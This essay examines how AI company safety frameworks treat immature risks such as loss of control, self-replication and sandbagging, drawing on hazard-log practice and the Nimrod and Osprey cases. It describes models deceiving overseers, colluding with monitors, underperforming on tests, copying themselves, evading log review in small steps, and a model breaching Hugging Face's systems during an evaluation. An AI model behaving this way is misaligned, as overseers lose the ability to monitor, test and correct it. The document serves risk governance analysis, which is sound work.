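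OpenAI split an earlier category called "Model Autonomy" instead of assessing loss of control against its criteria as a single risk. It fully tracks only one part, AI self-improvement. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a lower tier for further research, explaining that the threat models for these risks were "not yet sufficiently mature".

The choice is a little odd, because the threat model for self-improvement doesn't look much more mature. OpenAI describes the danger as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Faster research would create new risks that outpace the company's oversight, but OpenAI doesn't specify the final harm. A model that copies itself, acquires money and resists shutdown is a fairly concrete threat by comparison. Self-improvement is more convenient to measure,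 though. One version of its Critical threshold is a generational improvement in a model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI doesn't say that this was the reason for its choice, but it notes that the evaluations for self-improvement are distinct from those for the other two. Ease of measurement may have mattered more than a well-specified path to harm.

### Whether "plausible" is already met

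Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to supply the missing paths from hazard to consequence. Each model links a hazard to an event and then to a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them.

For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin took the steps from a fictional scenario and acknowledges that some readers may find them unrealistic. According to Chin, people who argue for this risk usually argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence, given certain assumptions about its goals, without explaining how it would physically happen.

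For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities. Companies adopt it widely, people lose jobs that pay enough to live on, and those who can't afford basic necessities lose their autonomy. Chin draws this path from existing work on gradual disempowerment. The paper gives no probabilities or severities for either path and presents each as one scenario among many.

Both cases already meet OpenAI's first criterion if it is read literally, because it requires only that someone can identify a causal pathway. Any coherent story, even a fictional one, would also meet it, so it excludes little. OpenAI's remark about immature threat models suggests that the company has a higher standard in mind, which it doesn't specify.

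One reasonable standard would be how many steps in a scenario have support from outside it. The pathogen path does well by this standard because its later steps have a precedent. As Chin notes, the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States without any help from modern AI. The open question is how much easier a model makes the earlier steps. Sudden takeover does badly, since it begins with a system far beyond human ability and Chin's historical parallel is the Chilean coup of 1973, which people carried out without AI.

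The gradual path falls somewhere in between. Employers already replace workers with machines. Chin also cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the American stock market before prices recovered, all within half an hour. The later step from losing work to losing autonomy is weak, because governments could tax the new wealth and share it out. The early steps still have better support than those of the sudden path, and statisticians could track several of them through employment and wage figures. OpenAI's second criterion, "measurable", requires evaluations of a model's capabilities, so such figures don't meet it. The gradual path therefore fails the criterion partly because it requires the wrong kind of measurement for this risk.

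### What the test leaves out

A measurability test sorts risks by whether people have good instruments for measuring them, which need not match how dangerous the risks are. NIST says that if an organisation can't measure an AI risk properly, it doesn't follow that the system poses either a high or a low risk. It also recommends that organisations identify and track emergent risks while they are still looking for ways to measure them.

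In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to the research tier. Some of its reasons concerned the danger itself, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Another was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That gives a private company good reason to doubt its own tests, but it doesn't change how much damage a nuclear weapon would do.

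Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, takes a narrower view than OpenAI. When it announced its framework, it wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025). The framework concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring" (Cohere, 2025). It leaves out risks from autonomous models because, Cohere says, the threat models and the methods for assessing these risks are immature.

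Part of Cohere's position is sensible. Many customers run its models on their own servers under their own security rules, and a tool that summarises company policies has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than a coding agent with passwords. A safety team could check this argument because it is based on the product and its setting. The immaturity of the methods is a different kind of reason, since it would apply equally to a harmless model and a very dangerous one.

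Cohere's table of harms shows how easily the likelihood of a harm can be confused with the amount of research on it. One row covers a model that summarises job applications and so contributes to discrimination. Cohere rates the likelihood as high because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm". The rating may well be right, but the amount of research mainly reflects how many people have chosen to study the harm. A team that applied this reasoning throughout its log would initially give new risks a low likelihood simply because they were new.

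The last two of OpenAI's criteria cause a separate problem for gradual harms. A slow harm often makes an old problem worse, so it may never look "net new". It also isn't instantaneous, so it must qualify as irremediable. Early in a shift from human to AI labour, governments would still have remedies, and the risk would fail the criterion. It would pass once the remedies had run out, when tracking it would be much less useful. A forecast that the harm will become irreversible might meet the criterion sooner, but would be hard to test.

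OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. It said persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and many of them needed society-wide solutions. The company still addresses the risk by banning political manipulation with its products and investigating influence operations. Manipulation does appear in the governance framework OpenAI wrote for regulators.

Defenders of an admission test can fairly reply that a risk excluded now can be admitted later. Loss of control was not among the threat models that METR listed for Meta in December 2025. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the document that OpenAI drew on, now makes it one of three main areas, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Until a risk is admitted, however, a reader who sees no entry for it may assume that the team investigated it and found it small.

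### Research without an entry

Supporters of the test also answer that a risk left out of the log can still get attention. Researchers can build threat models and devise tests for it while the log stays short enough to use. This is probably their best argument. Someone who has to invent a test for self-replication gains very little from a log row with five blank cells, and may get more done without a monthly review.

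OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. It came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Reports like these could eventually supply the counts and near misses that risk models lack, but they are less help with failures that haven't happened yet because they start from something a model has already done.

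In summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. At the time, OpenAI was fully tracking cyberattack capability but still treated long-range autonomy as a research topic. The cybersecurity row of its framework included a warning that a model with both could bypass sandboxes and monitoring. Supporters of an admission test can therefore point out that the framework had recorded the danger, under a category that had passed the test. Critics can answer that OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, but had left to research whether they would do it unprompted.

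OpenAI's response gives the critics some support. Before the incident, it monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or other use of a model with tools. It later widened the coverage and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach, so the rewrite is only weak evidence that the five criteria were at fault.

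Research alone doesn't settle who has to act on a result. Suppose a researcher finds, a month before a planned release, that the coding agent can copy itself without setting off an alarm. If the log has a row for this risk, the row has an owner, and the person who approves the release should see that it is open. Otherwise, the finding may sit in a research report that this person has no duty to read. The company could require researchers to report such results before each release, but it would then need a list of the risks to report on.

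## Placeholder entries in conventional safety engineering

On the third view, the log should have a row for the self-copying agent before a researcher has a finding to put in it. Engineers in older safety fields open placeholder entries because they find many hazards at the design stage, before the information needed to settle them exists. The Ministry of Defence procedure gives the example of a hazard whose control is an operating procedure that might not be written for a considerable time. If the team waited for the operating procedure before opening the entry, it could easily forget that the hazard needed one.

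### What the status labels mean

"Open" means that someone still has to put a control in place or confirm that it works. The rubbing brake line stays open until an inspector has checked the new route, even though its 1D rating is complete. "Unclassified" means that nobody has properly assigned a severity and a likelihood. "To be determined" usually refers to a single cell. "Under investigation" is a stronger claim than the others because it implies that somebody is working on the question. If that person moves to another project, the label becomes false even if nobody edits the entry.

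The coding agent's entry would be both open and unclassified. If the log has only one status column, a reader can't tell an entry that is waiting for a routine inspection from one about a hazard that nobody understands.

Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, a team can close a hazard without finishing the work on it by marking it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and giving a justification. A sceptical manager would probably want to mark loss of control "not considered credible". That could be reasonable if the justification is specific, for example that the model has no means of running code. Whoever gives the next model that ability can then find the old entry and reopen it.

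Only the log's administrator may add, edit or close hazards, and everyone else can only read them. This stops an engineer with a deadline from closing their own hazard, but the administrator isn't necessarily independent. If the main contractor runs the log, the administrator answers to the contractor's own safety engineer.

### What has to happen before operation

British safety engineers call a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, when reducing it further would take effort or money grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence treats any argument that a risk is ALARP as provisional until staff confirm that every control is in place. Equipment should not enter service, or undergo trials in which it could hurt people, until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. In exceptional cases, military officials can make the declaration while some controls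 are still missing, but only under strict guidelines.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP12* (2011) requires safety case reports to address the safety of planned trials before any significant trial phase begins.

A company that followed these rules would have to settle the coding agent's open entries before connecting it to internal servers, not just before release, because the agent can already do damage there. That is feasible for the narrow entry about passwords but much harder for the broad one about loss of control. To declare that risk ALARP, someone would need at least a rough idea of how much risk each further control would remove. Getting that estimate may require a scientific result that nobody knows how to produce, whereas somebody does know how to write the ministry's missing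 operating procedure.

The rules also work best when equipment must satisfy them before it enters service. They are less effective when somebody finds a hazard in equipment that people already rely on, as the British military relied on the Nimrod.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled from a tanker during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. The last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

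The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air pipe in an enclosed bay low in the fuselage. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases, points out that in this account the overflow valve and the pipe were both working as designed, so mechanics looking for broken parts would have found none. To find the hazard, somebody had to ask what would happen when a valve that released fuel sat just in front of a bay with a very hot pipe in it.

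The people preparing the safety case were supposed to ask that sort of question. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases from 2001, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work finished in 2005 and cost about £400,000.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both. For many of the unresolved hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

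Haddon-Cave found that, at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. Neither of them checked, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

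The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". The safety case contained factual errors that made the fire risk look smaller than it was. *MASSC Issue 3* recounts that the safety case credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist. It also stated that the hot pipe was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, although service records from 1988 showed about 30 such leaks a year.

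Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He criticised all three organisations, as well as years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. He also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems (2009) replied that it had already learnt from the mistakes in its safety review. According to the Campaign Against Arms Trade's press release *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), BAE's chairman was less accepting of the review's conclusions.

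The fatal hazard, H73, was a placeholder entry, and its labels "Open" and "Unclassified" were accurate. The hazard log became misleading when the project team replaced them with "Tolerable", a rating that looked final but had no sound analysis behind it. A rule that banned unresolved entries would have pushed BAE Systems to invent such a rating sooner. However, the accurate labels did not protect the crew, because the aircraft kept flying in the same way whatever the log contained.

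Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would stop setting out to prove a system safe. The armed forces would write them in-house, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and a single risk register would support each one. In *Nimrod Review*, a public statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. *RA1205 Issue 8*, a later military regulation, requires a safety case for every aircraft on the British military register.

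### Entries that stay open for years

The programme office for the Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, correctly labelled many hazards but kept them open for a very long time. The aircraft had four fatal accidents between 2022 and late 2025, which killed 20 service members.

*Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that officials had closed 45 of the aircraft's risk assessments and left 34 unresolved. Six of the 34 covered general dangers such as bird strikes, which the programme had accepted for the aircraft's whole life. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years. GAO also found that nobody had established who was responsible for making sure known risks were dealt with. The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendations, but all of them were still open in July 2026.

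A separate Navy review linked the old entries to accidents. Defense One (2025) quotes the review's finding that the programme office had identified and logged certain risks but not resolved them in time, with catastrophic outcomes in 5 of 12 mishaps. The Air Current describes twelve unresolved risks with the same rating as the brake line, catastrophic but unlikely. Six of these had already occurred in flight, in 74 events, three of which had catastrophic outcomes.

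A hazard can properly stay open for years while engineers design and fit a new part, so an entry's age alone doesn't prove neglect. Some of the Osprey remedies were expensive, long-term engineering projects, such as changes to the metal used in the gearboxes, and several services with fleets of different sizes had to agree on priorities. Newsday reports that unresolved catastrophic risks had been open for an average of six years across the rest of the Navy's aircraft, against more than ten for the Osprey. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), an opinion piece, objects that GAO treats accidents with quite different causes as a property of the aircraft. That may be a fair objection to comparing accident rates, but it is less persuasive against the Navy's finding, which links accidents to particular risks that officials had already logged.

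Cases in which a provisional entry clearly prevented an accident are harder to document, because governments hold inquiries into crashes but not into accidents that were avoided. The Osprey's 45 closed assessments may include some successes, but closure shows only that officials considered the work finished. The best-documented benefit, a more modest one, is that entries give investigators evidence. The Osprey's entries had dates, so auditors could work out how long each risk had waited, and H73 had a number and a history, so Haddon-Cave could trace who had handled it. Without the entries, both inquiries would have had much less evidence. The case for placeholders therefore rests more on reasoning about what went wrong than on a record of accidents avoided.

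### What separates a useful placeholder from a stale one

H73 and the old Osprey entries had labels, but they lacked some or all of five things that would have made the labels useful.

The Ministry of Defence procedure assigns owners to controls rather than hazards, so an entry with no controls yet has only the official in overall charge, who may be responsible for hundreds of other entries. A placeholder therefore needs someone to be responsible for the unanswered question until there are controls to assign.

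That person needs a question they can answer. "Further work required" gives them no way to tell when they have finished. For H73, a better version would have been "Can fuel released during refuelling reach the hot pipe?" Earlier flights had already given engineers evidence on this, showing that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and that fuel running along the outside of the fuselage could get back in through joints and seals.

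The entry also needs a cautious interim assumption that changes how people use the system while the question is open. The people involved with the Nimrod instead assumed that it was safe until somebody proved otherwise. If the project team had assumed that fuel could reach the pipe, it might have stopped refuelling in the air or told crews to keep the pipe switched off in flight, which would have reduced the air conditioning. Either restriction would have made some missions harder.

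A trigger brings the entry back to someone's attention when circumstances change. In November 2004, part of the hot-air ducting burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". If H73 had listed any duct failure as a trigger, the burst would have required a review of the hazard almost two years before the accident. The 74 Osprey events could also have served as triggers. The ministry's current procedure has teams update the log after a relevant incident, but someone still has to recognise that the incident is relevant, which is easier to decide in advance.

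Finally, an expiry date covers the case in which no accident, design change or report of something odd triggers a review. Without an expiry date, the entry can then sit untouched for nine years.

The safety team could write all five for the possibility that its coding agent can copy itself.

| Feature | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of security |
| Question | Can the agent start a copy of itself on another server without setting off an alarm? |
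| Interim assumption | It can, so it runs only on servers that cannot reach the rest of the network |
| Trigger | A new model version, an unexplained computing job, or a request to connect the agent to another system |
| Expiry date | 60 days after opening, or the release decision if that comes first |

None of these cells requires a probability, and the team could fill them in on the day somebody raised the hazard. But like the narrow entry about passwords, this entry covers only one route to losing control, and the team could not write a useful question for a route nobody has imagined.

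### The appearance of control and the expiry rule

Critics of placeholders worry that an entry can reassure people who never read it. A manager who hears that the company "tracks" loss of control may assume that somebody is managing the risk. Haddon-Cave called the general problem "paper safety", and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes his complaint of a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety".

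Summaries widen the gap. Haddon-Cave cites an example from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, in which a diagram in a safety case states that all identified hazards have been acceptably dealt with and refers the reader to the hazard log for details. The log's account is more complicated, but most readers stop at the diagram. On the Nimrod, even a reader who wanted the details would have struggled to get them, because staff could get full access to the safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, and very few people at the base that operated the aircraft knew it existed.

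Defenders of placeholders reply that an expiry rule deals with this. If every unresolved entry expires on a fixed date, no one can cite a nine-year-old entry as evidence that a risk is under control. Someone has to resolve the entry or admit openly within the company that they can't.

How well this works depends on what happens when the date arrives. If the entry closes automatically, a risk that nobody understands will look as if it has been cleared. If the owner can extend the date with a click, the entry will probably become another Osprey entry with a longer list of dates. If managers insist on a rating, the deadline will put pressure on the owner, who can produce a bad rating faster than a good one and may, like the Nimrod project team with H73, choose one that lets work continue.

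The safer default is for permission to expire along with the entry. On day 60, the coding agent would stop running unless someone outside the project team agreed in writing to an extension, with the interim restrictions still in force. Unlike a gate at the start of service, this can remove a system that is already in use. However, a team may be less willing to open an entry that could later halt its own work. The company can reduce this reluctance by making the first consequence fairly mild, such as keeping the agent on isolated servers, and stopping the agent completely only if questions remain unanswered after several extensions.

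Expiry dates also require reviews, which take time and so limit how many placeholders a log can hold. If a team opens four a month and each takes nine months to resolve on average, it will have about 4 × 9 = 36 open at any time. Reviewing each one every three months means twelve reviews a month. At half an hour each, they take six of the ten hours a month that the team in the earlier example had for its entire log. If the average time to resolve a placeholder doubled to eighteen months, the reviews would take twelve hours a month, and the team would have to shorten them, find more staff or drop some of the questions.

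## Research categories and exploratory levels in AI company frameworks

Some AI companies already keep something like placeholder entries in their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI lists "Research Categories", which are capability areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its five criteria for full tracking. Google called its section on misalignment "exploratory" for more than a year before it set a level with consequences. These entries record poorly understood risks but don't necessarily oblige anyone to act.

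### OpenAI's second tier

*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of version 2, called the new categories "future-facing". The framework pairs each of the five with a "potential response", which seems to mean what OpenAI might do if it found the capability in a model.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
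| Sandbagging | Perform so differently in tests and in real use that the tests are invalid | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | Convert to a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with models that monitor it, or plant flaws in safety code | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, require a safety argument that holds up despite this ability |
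| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or get closer to a nuclear one without detection | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI puts a capability on this list either because researchers need to do more work before they can measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. Sandbagging is an example of the second reason. If a model deliberately fails a biology test, OpenAI might release it without the protections it needs.

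The response to sandbagging is also the most practical of the five. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 60 per cent on a hacking test, and it scores 40. Researchers notice that it does worse whenever a question looks like part of a safety test, and that it scores 70 on equally hard questions that don't look like a test. A cautious upper bound on its ability would be at least 70, so OpenAI would treat the model as over the threshold, even if nobody knew why it had underperformed. The framework doesn't explain how to set the bound when researchers have no disguised questions.

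The response to undermining safeguards is similar. If researchers found that a model could collude with the model monitoring it, OpenAI could no longer rely on that monitor in its safety argument.

For all five categories, OpenAI promises to develop the threat models, work on better tests (alone or with partners) and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible", and to review the latest research periodically. OpenAI sends the results of these reviews to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which considers whether the evidence is strong enough to recommend changing OpenAI's practices or the framework. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision.

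### The split of "model autonomy"

OpenAI moved three of the five categories down from the higher tier. In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to give each tracked area, including nuclear capabilities and "model autonomy", one risk level before safeguards and another after them. Version 2 moved nuclear capabilities to the lower tier, along with every part of model autonomy except AI self-improvement.

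Self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication are worth separating because a model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model might speed up AI research by answering scientists' questions without acting on its own. An agent might run a week-long cyberattack but be unable to keep running after someone cuts off its server. A simple computer worm can copy itself but does no research. A single score for "autonomy" would not show which of these abilities a model had.

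That explains the split better than it explains the demotion, which OpenAI attributed to immature threat models. OpenAI said both demoted parts "could qualify in the future", but their new status as Research Categories does not in itself commit the company to set thresholds, test before each major release, prepare safeguards or publish the scope of its tests.

Outsiders paid the new tier little attention at the time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, mentions the categories under the heading "Noncentral stuff".

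OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether rather than moving it to the lower tier of Research Categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post by thezvi, objects that the need for society-wide solutions doesn't excuse the company from acting as well. It quotes a suggestion from OpenAI's o3 model that persuasion should return as at least a Research Category. The model's opinion adds little support, but the objection is reasonable because a Research Category mainly commits OpenAI to studying the risk.

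### Autonomous replication as a placeholder entry

OpenAI never presented its list as a hazard log, so it would be unfair to expect the published table to have all five features of a useful placeholder. But a safety team would have to add the missing ones before copying the autonomous replication row into its own log.

| Feature | In OpenAI's table of categories | Elsewhere in the framework |
|---|---|---|
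| Owner | None | The Safety Advisory Group receives the reviews, but no named person has to do the work |
| Question | A definition that someone could turn into a question | A promise to develop the threat model and tests |
| Interim assumption | None | None specific to replication |
| Trigger | None, although the table gives the action that would follow | "Sufficient evidence", as judged by the advisory group |
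| Expiry date | None | A review of the whole framework at least once a year |

The table supplies at most one of the five, the question, and only in rough form. It also lists converting the category to a tracked one as the potential response, but not what finding would lead to that. The framework has a fast track that lets the advisory group consider a rapidly developing risk without waiting for a routine review, but someone still has to notice the risk and request the fast track.

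Even the question is harder to use than it looks, because the definition requires severe harm in OpenAI's sense, and a coding agent that copies itself to two servers overnight falls far short of that.

The model must also do all this without using a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, so an agent that escaped by hacking would come under cybersecurity. The exclusion prevents double counting and puts such escapes in a category with stronger duties. But it could mislead a manager who watched only the replication row. As models got better at escaping by hacking, fewer of their escapes would count as autonomous replication, and the row could show no increase while the danger grew.

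A safety team could write a more workable version by asking whether a model with a rented server and $100 can keep a copy of itself running for a week while staff try to shut it down. The head of containment research could be responsible for answering the question. Until someone had an answer, the team would assume it was "yes" for any model that passed tests of the separate steps, such as renting a server and installing software on it, and would keep those models off the open internet. The entry would expire after six months, and an unexplained copy would trigger an immediate review.

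Outsiders also can't tell who at OpenAI would be responsible for such a question. The first version of the framework assigned the technical work to a Preparedness team, which reported regularly to the advisory group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if OpenAI is right, version 2 doesn't say who is responsible for each Research Category, so an outsider can't tell from the framework whether responsibility for the replication question has changed.

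### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a Research Category helped determine whether a safeguard applied to a coding agent that OpenAI had released. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model at that level.

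The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had concluded from testing that the model lacked such autonomy.

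The framework's cybersecurity row includes the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the safeguards has no such condition, so the literal wording supports the Midas Project's reading. But OpenAI has a fair point about the purpose of the rule, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack of its own.

The framework also allows the two readings to be reconciled. To argue that a model is safe against misalignment, a company can, among other options, use tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. On that reading, OpenAI still had to produce a report, but could have relied largely on those tests. The system card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment, where such an argument would fit naturally.

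The quality of the tests is harder to judge. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks", but a model could spend all day on a programming job without coming close to the Research Category's threshold, which is enough independent action to complete a serious attack. Still, OpenAI had put long-range autonomy in the lower tier because its threat model was immature. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the safety documents for an earlier OpenAI product, had criticised the company for apparently not measuring autonomy at all. If the tests had improved little since then, OpenAI was using a weak negative result in the lower tier to switch off a safeguard in the upper one.

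An interim assumption would have settled what to do while the tests remained weak. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent an expected loss of 50 units if the model is sufficiently autonomous. The safeguard is worth adopting whenever the probability of sufficient autonomy is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. A company that waits for its tests to demonstrate autonomy could skip the safeguard even when that probability is 30 per cent. With these figures, "autonomous until shown otherwise" is much the better default, although a company could reasonably choose the opposite if the safeguard were expensive and the possible loss small.

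On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security for Astra as a precaution because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It confirmed that Astra had this capability in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, more than three weeks later. "Cannot rule out" was a usable standard because cybersecurity was a tracked category with a defined threshold, whereas long-range autonomy has no published threshold.

### Misalignment in Google's framework

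Google and OpenAI use the word "tracked" for opposite tiers. OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are its upper tier, while Google's "Tracked Capability Levels" are its lower tier, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google calls its upper tier "Critical Capability Levels".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* added misalignment to its lower tier in stages. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had an exploratory section on it. Version 3.0, from September 2025, set out illustrative levels but gave no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, replaced the exploratory section with a combined one on misalignment and AI research. It includes a Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness".

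Google defines situational awareness as an "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as an "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the level when its instrumental reasoning (its ability to work out steps towards a goal) gives it enough of both that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For example, a coding agent might discover that staff review its logs only on weekdays, then copy a forbidden file on Saturday in pieces too small to set off an alarm.

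The wording "cannot rule out" makes weak evidence count in favour of caution. If Google's tests are too poor to show that a model lacks these abilities, the model should reach the level sooner. The safety team in the earlier example could fill in its half-empty row with "We cannot rule out that the agent could avoid our monitoring", a claim it can defend without giving a probability.

Once a model reaches the level, Google says it will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk. It may consider the model's inclinations, its capabilities and the company's defences. The assessments also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google says it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts).

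Version 3.1 also adds a rule for accepting the risk. Google must consider its security adequate. Before an external release or a high-risk internal use, it must also judge either that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. Further development of the model doesn't require this second judgement.

This is an improvement on an exploratory section, but it leaves Google a lot of discretion. "Periodic" has no defined interval, and Google can accept a risk it assesses as acceptable, with no stated threshold. The option of relying on the model's inclinations is also awkward at this level, because a model that can get around basic oversight could behave well only while someone is watching. A clean record under basic oversight is therefore weak evidence of its inclinations, and Google would need evidence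 from stronger checks.

The upper tier has stricter requirements, including a safety case. Google uses AI research ability to decide when misalignment belongs in this tier, and sets two Critical levels for that ability. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google thinks harm from misalignment, misuse and wider social effects may become severe at these levels.

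Research ability is a convenient stand-in because Google can see its own research speed up but can't directly observe a model's hidden aim. It is an imperfect one, since a model that was mediocre at AI research but excellent at avoiding oversight would stay in the lower tier, even if it had access to Google's security systems.

Google also labels a Critical level "exploratory". It says that research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage and that its level for "harmful manipulation" may change substantially. It still recommends a security standard for any model that reaches the level, and it applies the same process of safeguards and review as for other misuse. OpenAI removed persuasion, a similar risk, from its framework. Google's approach shows that a company can admit that a threshold is provisional and still attach duties to it.

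### Anthropic's open-ended assessments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also had an intermediate category. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed significant investigation, but set no threshold or required safeguards for them. Anthropic promised to keep assessing the capability and said that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary.

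For misalignment, the company has relied more on long written arguments. In a pilot report in October 2025, it examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered the model's behaviour and capabilities and how well staff could monitor it, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. The company revised its policy in February 2026 and made risk reports a regular part of its process.

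A report like this suits a threat that no single test can measure, because it can combine several kinds of weak evidence and explain how they fit together. It is also less likely than a threshold to omit a risk just because nobody has quantified it. However, "very low" may mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another. A safety team could cite such a report as the evidence for a hazard log entry, but the entry would still need a trigger for rechecking the argument, such as a new model or an unexpected incident.

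### Promotion or a parking place

Misalignment in Google's framework is the best example of a second-tier risk moving up. It went from an exploratory section to a level with consequences in a little over fourteen months. The definition hardly changed, since version 2.0 already had a level in nearly the same words. Google mainly added a duty to keep assessing the risk and a rule for accepting it.

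A company can therefore attach duties to an entry before it has a mature threat model, which weakens OpenAI's explanation for keeping long-range autonomy and replication as research categories. OpenAI could fairly answer that Google's duties are loose enough to adopt easily for a risk nobody can measure. A Critical level in an OpenAI tracked category involves a firm threshold and a halt to development, which would be harder to apply to such a risk.

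None of OpenAI's five research categories has become a tracked category in a published version of its framework since April 2025. Judging them by that count alone is a little unfair, because conversion is the listed response for only one of them, replication. Sandbagging is useful as a research category because it changes how researchers interpret every other test. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card documents sandbagging, so OpenAI has not ignored it.

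"Parking place" better describes the categories of long-range autonomy and replication. OpenAI wrote that, as the first category matured, it would decide how autonomy should affect its governance and might set milestones for safeguards. The published framework still has no such milestones, and it sets no date by which OpenAI must either promote the replication category or explain why it hasn't. Parking a risk can delay work on it, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that an unfinished category can also affect a decision about a model already on its way to users.

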